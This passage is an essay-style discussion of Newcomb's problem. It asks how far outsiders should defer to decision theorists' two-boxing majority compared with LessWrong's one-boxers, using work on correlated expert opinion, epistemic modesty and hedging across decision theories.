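Here the followers of CDT can ask why the followers of EDT aren't rich. Ahmed answers that we should compare people who have the same information when they choose, and someone who already knows that their bet will win gets more by betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz replies that this judges decisions by EDT's own standard. He would compare people who face the same box contents, but he concedes that he can't justify this without assuming his own view either. He thinks "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments beg the question whichever side uses them.

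This exchange rules out the possibility that specialists two-box because they don't know that one-boxers usually end up richer. But if the dispute is about which comparison matters, and no neutral argument settles that, the majority view reflects trained judgment more than a result that others can check.

### The rational act and the best program

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from people reading the question differently. Suppose a survey asks Ann and Ben, "One box or two boxes?" Ann takes the question to be about what to do when standing in front of the boxes, and answers "two". Ben takes it to be about how to program a robot that will meet the predictor later, and answers "one". They may agree completely, because Ann would also program the robot to one-box, and Ben might accept that taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 once the prediction has been made.

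In the 2013 thread, a commenter with a background in philosophy argued that this accounts for much of the gap between philosophers and casual LessWrong readers. The commenter wrote that nearly all defenders of CDT agree that someone picking a decision theory in advance should pick one that one-boxes, but that they two-box because they count only the money a decision causes. By that count, taking the second box adds $1,000, and the million comes from having been the kind of person the predictor expected to one-box. Schwarz likewise says that everyone agrees about what to choose before the prediction, but that this isn't the choice in Newcomb's problem.

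To the extent that this is right, specialists' two-boxing isn't evidence against building machines that one-box, and people who one-box with Ben's question in mind aren't disagreeing with the specialists. Nobody knows how many respondents had each question in mind. One-boxers and two-boxers also don't divide neatly by which question they ask. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz answers the engineer's question by saying that for a world like ours he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. That agent would two-box, but it would hardly ever meet a predictor.

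Yudkowsky rejects the distinction because he thinks a rational program is one that finds the rational decision, so the best program can't recommend an irrational act. He argues that CDT fails this test of consistency. A CDT agent that could rewrite its own code at 7 p.m. would turn itself into an agent that one-boxes if the predictor examines the code after 7 p.m., but still two-boxes if the predictor examined it at 6:59, even if the predictor took the coming rewrite into account. He also denies that the game is unfair to rational people. He compares that complaint to saying that a cliff punishes people who decide to jump, since the predictor responds only to what you choose and not to how you reach the choice.

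The commenter replied that a decision and a program have different effects, so the best decision need not be the one the best program makes. So Yudkowsky really disagrees with the two-boxers, because he knows which question they are answering and thinks their answer is wrong.

### Does philosophical training improve judgment?

If the dispute depends on trained judgment, it matters whether philosophical training makes people better at judging thought experiments. Timothy Williamson defended the idea that it does in *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011). Experimenters had found that lay people's verdicts on philosophical cases vary with irrelevant factors. Williamson replied that philosophers, unlike the people tested, learn to attend to the details of a case and work out what follows from them. He put the burden of proof on those who think this training makes no difference.

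In two studies, from 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. In the second study, they also described one choice in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The philosophers' answers shifted about as much as other people's. Encouraging participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues were no less affected.

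Bourget and Chalmers found a similar effect in the 2020 survey. Respondents considered whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it would kill one, and whether to push a man off a footbridge into a trolley's path to save five. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 32.9% also refused to divert the trolley if they had seen the footbridge case first, about twice the 16.5% among those who saw it second.

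Results on moral cases carry over to Newcomb's problem only in part. The trolley effect seems to be unusually strong. Bourget and Chalmers tested all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions, including those with Newcomb's problem. Only two pairs passed a threshold that one pair would be expected to pass by chance, and neither involved Newcomb's problem. Many philosophers also back their answer to it with an explicit argument, which should make the answer steadier than a gut reaction to pushing someone off a bridge. And an order of cases that varies at random from person to person can't produce a majority of 35 to 10, because it sways some people one way and some the other.

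The lay majority reversed between the two game-show experiments, which differed in their wording and comprehension questions, among other things. If decision theorists mostly learn the problem from textbooks that stress the fixed contents of the boxes, and are as sensitive to wording as the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, this shared presentation could have moved many of them in the same direction. Nobody seems to have tested differently worded versions on specialists.

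## How far an outsider should defer, and to whom

An outsider who can't settle Newcomb's problem by argument could count the specialists on each side. Suppose each of the 45 who took a side in 2020 is right 60% of the time and judges independently of the others. Each two-boxer's answer then multiplies the odds that two-boxing is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each one-boxer's answer divides them by 1.5. There are 25 more two-boxers than one-boxers, so the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the power of 25, or about 25,000. An outsider who started at 50% would end up more than 99.99% sure that two-boxing is right.

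A survey can't justify that much confidence, and most of the excess comes from assuming that the answers are independent. By a standard statistical formula, *n* people whose answers correlate at *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, the 45 specialists count as about 3. Shrinking the lead of 25 in the same proportion leaves about 1.8, and 1.5 to the power of 1.8 is about 2.

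| Correlation between specialists | Independent judges they are worth | Likelihood ratio for two-boxing | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 25,000 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 61% |

The 60% accuracy figure and the correlations are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured either for decision theorists. The discount is also rough, because the formula is meant for averages, not likelihood ratios. At a correlation of 0.3, an accuracy of 55% would give a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and 70% would give 4.4. A bigger field wouldn't help much, because at that correlation even a million specialists would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent judges.

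### When another expert adds evidence

"Correlation" here has to mean agreement among specialists beyond what the truth would explain. Good mathematicians agree about sums because they all get them right, and that doesn't make their agreement worthless.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between experts who disagree. In one example, a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. Once the novice knows the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement gives the novice no further evidence, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

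Followers' agreement can add no evidence even if they sometimes disagree with the person they follow. Suppose a student adopts her supervisor's view 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Her agreement multiplies the odds that the view is right by 0.8/0.8, which doesn't change them. Goldman calls such a student a "non-discriminating reflector". If she would instead adopt his view 80% of the time when it is right but only 40% of the time when it is wrong, her agreement would double the odds.

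A second expert's agreement can be useful if she reached the view independently, as a second eyewitness would. It can also be useful if she heard a colleague's reasons, looked for objections that the colleague never considered, and agreed only after answering them. Goldman thinks novices can often expect this kind of scrutiny from scientists, who criticize one another's work.

Decision theorists criticize one another, so they are clearly not just repeating a leader's view. But criticism makes their agreement informative only if it would have exposed a mistake. If two-boxing is wrong because the dominance argument rests on an appealing but false principle, a specialist who finds that principle obvious will accept the argument even after an honest, careful check. She would accept it whether or not the principle was true.

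David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies his general principle that opinions that aren't independent add nothing. He thinks Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and similar examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey made a different argument against the principle in 2013, which Zach Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* using a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth's. If Chad checked Beth's answer first, or even just checked that Beth is good at logic, his agreement is worth something. If he copied blindly, he isn't Beth's equal as a reasoner, and we can discount him for that reason without a principle about dependence.

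Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is equally rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people tell it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should still consider the two answers about equally likely, because there are only two results to compare, one from each method. On his account, an opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted.

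This fits Newcomb's problem well. Anyone who knows that a philosopher accepts CDT can usually predict that she will two-box, so her answer about the boxes adds little to the fact that she accepts the theory. Unlike the people in Barnett's story, though, decision theorists know both methods and choose between them. The survey is therefore more like a vote on which theory is better, and the votes count as evidence to the extent that specialists made that choice for themselves. So an outsider should care less about how many people two-box than about how many of them seriously considered EDT and rejected it.

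### The case for modesty and the case against

Epistemic modesty is the view that your credence should follow that of the relevant experts and peers, with no extra weight for your own impression. Suppose two equally good botanists look at a tree, and one is 80% confident that it is an oak while the other is 40% confident. A bystander who knows only that they are equally good should settle on something like 60%. The botanists know this about each other too, so neither should stick to their original figure just because that is how the tree looks to them. If the other person knows much more about trees than you do, you should move most of the way to their view.

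Defenders of this position say that anyone who dismisses an expert group has to explain why its members all go wrong, and that the explanation mustn't apply equally to the critic. Showing that the experts have some bias isn't enough, because they may still be more reliable than the critic overall. If the critic disqualifies them, the next-best group of experts takes their place.

The self-selection and training objections explain how most specialists could be wrong together, but give no reason to think a one-boxer on LessWrong would escape the same influences. Philosophers in general, the next-best group to defer to, also lean toward two-boxing, though by a smaller margin. A modest outsider who gave up on the specialists would therefore move closer to an even split but still slightly favor two-boxing.

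But being modest doesn't require her to believe whatever most specialists believe. More than a fifth of them one-box, and she has to allow for the ways their opinions depend on one another. To do that she must look into how decision theorists form their views, which takes some of the judgment she was hoping to leave to them. Few epistemologists accept strong modesty, so deferring to them also gives her reason to doubt it.

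Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks experts are most likely to be wrong together when nobody in a position to correct the mistake would gain from doing so, and that outsiders can sometimes spot such cases by looking at the incentives. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. Its officials knew much more economics than he did, but they had little to gain personally from getting the policy right.

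In decision theory, a philosopher who found a decisive argument for one-boxing would become famous, and defenders of EDT already publish books and papers. But that fame depends on persuading colleagues, who may not be persuaded if they share a mistaken intuition. A wrong answer also has no practical consequences, since no one has to live with the results of two-boxing in front of a real predictor. These incentives give an outsider some reason to think the field has heard the case for one-boxing, but much less reason to think it has judged that case correctly.

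### LessWrong's own majority

In LessWrong's 2012 survey, 61.4% of respondents were one-boxers, 6.6% were two-boxers, and the rest took no side. If each respondent who chose a side were an independent judge with 60% accuracy, the likelihood ratio for one-boxing would be a 115-digit number, far larger than the specialists' ratio of 25,000.

With a correlation of 0.3, the 804 readers who chose a side also count as only about 3 independent judges, and their ratio drops to about 3, which would still slightly outweigh the specialists' ratio of 2. With correlation this high, the size of either group hardly matters, and the weight of its opinion depends almost entirely on how well a typical member judges the problem. If forum readers are right only 52% of the time, for example, their ratio is about 1.2.

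In the comments on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, one reader said that most people on the forum one-box because Yudkowsky promotes it, "That's it." Another asked how they knew, and the first admitted that it was a plausible guess. A third split the guess into several explanations:

- Readers have seen strong arguments for one-boxing that most philosophers haven't.
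- The forum attracts and keeps people who already leaned toward one-boxing.
- Readers copy Yudkowsky because of his status.
- One-boxing is the right answer.

The same commenter also suggested more specific explanations, for instance that atheists elsewhere two-box to reject a godlike predictor, whereas LessWrong readers are used to thinking about godlike AI. Someone else pointed out that being right wouldn't by itself explain the readers' view. There would also have to be a reason they were better than decision theorists at spotting the right answer, most likely that they had read better arguments. That person suspected that arguments, recruitment and copying all played a part, but didn't know how much each contributed.

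One reader remembered finding two-boxing obviously correct and switching to one-boxing only after reading LessWrong, so the forum's attracting people who already one-box can't fully explain its readers' views. Another suggested a control group of people who resemble LessWrong readers but haven't read about Newcomb's problem there. If they one-boxed at the same rate as LessWrong readers, neither the forum's arguments nor its leader would explain the readers' one-boxing. Nobody in the thread reported trying this.

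A one-boxer who discounts the specialists' agreement because of recruitment and copying has to discount the forum's agreement for the same reasons. The specialists do have one advantage, because they have heard each side argued at length by people who believe it.

### Judging the experts

Goldman thinks past track records may be an outsider's best evidence about which experts are better. An outsider can't check the calculation behind a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see whether it came true. Decision theorists have no such record on Newcomb's problem, because they already agree about who would leave with more money, and no later event will show who chose rationally.

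*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by C. Thi Nguyen, calls a field a cognitive island if it takes expertise in the field to recognize its experts. Such a field has no test whose results an outsider can judge, and it isn't connected to any field that has one. Particle physics isn't an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen suggests that morality and aesthetics are likely islands, and that philosophy is perhaps one too.

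Decision theory is connected to economics and statistics, which face practical tests. These tests don't help much here, because CDT and EDT give the same advice in most ordinary decisions. A successful investment strategy might show that maximizing expected value is useful, but not which kind of expected value to maximize when the two kinds recommend different choices.

An outsider can sometimes reasonably judge decision theorists by their answer to Newcomb's problem itself, and trust them less for two-boxing. If a doctor you trust recommends a sleeping pill on homeopathic grounds, you should trust her less about sleeping pills. Likewise, someone with excellent independent reasons to be 99% sure of one-boxing should think a bit less of people who reject it. Evidence that favors two-boxing by a likelihood ratio of 2 would lower that person's confidence only to 98%.

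This depends, however, on the outsider being 99% confident that one-boxing is right. An outsider who is only 50% confident has no reason to trust anyone less for two-boxing, since for all she knows they are right. Nguyen warns that on a cognitive island our own errors can lead us to trust bad experts, who then make the errors worse. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

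A less circular approach is to see how decision theorists do on other questions. Bensinger tried this in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. A selection, from the departments comparable to those of 2009:

| Answer | Decision theorists | Philosophers in those departments |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity is psychological | 67% of 18 | 44% of 598 |
| Uploading your mind to a computer is death | 8% of 12 | 54% of 369 |
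| There is no objectively special present (the B-theory of time) | 63% of 16 | 44% of 449 |
| Many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics | 63% of 8 | 24% of 197 |
| Theism | 14% of 22 | 13% of 645 |

Bensinger thought the decision theorists did very well on every question he considered except theism, where they were average. He also scored each field by adding its share of theists to the lead of the A-theory of time (on which the present is objectively special) over the B-theory, with lower scores being better. Decision theory tied for second, behind philosophy of physical science. He wondered why he and the decision theorists had not come to agree more, and became more hopeful about productive discussion with them.

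The answers on personal identity also count against a popular explanation of the dispute, that academics two-box because they identify with their physical bodies, while LessWrong readers identify with the algorithm that makes their decisions. Twelve of the 18 decision theorists chose the psychological view, which is much closer to the algorithm than to the body. Bensinger took this to mean either that the explanation is wrong or that these decision theorists haven't followed their view of identity through to its conclusions.

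The numbers are tiny, since the 63% is five people out of eight. The choice of questions is a bigger problem, because Bensinger graded the answers by his own opinions. He counted belief in the A-theory as a sign of scientific illiteracy because the theory seems to conflict with special relativity. A commenter replied that philosophers who defend the A-theory know about relativity and have published answers to the objection. Bensinger said he hadn't read the papers the commenter linked, and that their existence alone didn't persuade him.

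For someone who shares Bensinger's opinions, though, the exercise should count slightly against one-boxing. The people who disagree with him about Newcomb's problem turned out to be unusually sensible by a standard he chose himself. He took this as grounds for hope that they could be persuaded, but it is equally a reason to think that he might be the one who should change his mind.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

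An outsider may think that two-boxing is probably right and still have a reason to take one box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is $979,000 better than two-boxing according to EDT, and $1,000 worse according to CDT. If she weights these amounts by her credence in each theory, one-boxing is better whenever her credence in EDT is above about 0.1%. If she is 67% confident in CDT and 33% confident in EDT, one-boxing is better by about $322,000.

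Shulman made a version of this argument in 2013, writing that "even a modest credence" in a theory favoring one-boxing could justify the act. He suspected that LessWrong readers might one-box partly as a hedge, and he polled their confidence as a weak test. Of those who answered, 77% were at least 80% confident in one-boxing. That looks more like conviction than hedging, although someone hedging could also be very confident about which act to choose.

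The philosopher William MacAskill developed the idea in *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty* (2016). He argues that we should treat uncertainty about decision theories much like ordinary uncertainty about the world, weighing how likely each theory is and how much is at stake according to it. This would explain why people's answers shift with the amounts of money, a pattern that Nozick noticed and neither theory explains by itself. With a 99% predictor, the credence in EDT that makes one-boxing the better choice varies widely with those amounts.

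| In the visible box | Possible prize in the opaque box | Gain from one-boxing by EDT | Loss by CDT | Credence in EDT needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | $979,999 | $1 | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $1,500 | $470 | $1,000 | 68% |
| $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | 92% |

Some of Shulman's commenters reasoned this way without any theory. One said they would take one box because it wasn't worth risking a million dollars for an extra thousand. When asked what they would do if the opaque box held at most $1,500, they switched to two boxes, then decided they would probably still take one if the predictor was reliable enough.

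If specialists hedge too, the survey is harder to interpret. A decision theorist who is 95% confident in CDT could honestly answer "one box" if she takes the question to be about what she would do, and "two boxes" if she takes it to be about which act is rational.

The main objection to hedging is that the stakes may not be comparable across theories. EDT's $979,000 measures how much better the news would be if you one-boxed, and CDT's $1,000 measures how much you would lose by doing so. Both are in dollars, but a causal decision theorist can say that good news you did nothing to bring about is no reason to act, so the $979,000 should have no weight against the $1,000. The natural reply is that the two theories value the outcomes identically and agree about ordinary choices, where an act is evidence only for what it causes. That seems a good reason to use the same scale for both, though not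 a conclusive one.

Even with a common scale, it is odd for a theory with a credence of 0.2% to decide the matter. Under the same rule, any far-fetched theory could determine our choices if the rewards it implied were large enough. One alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely, however high the stakes are under the others. An outsider who followed the specialists and adopted this alternative would take both boxes.
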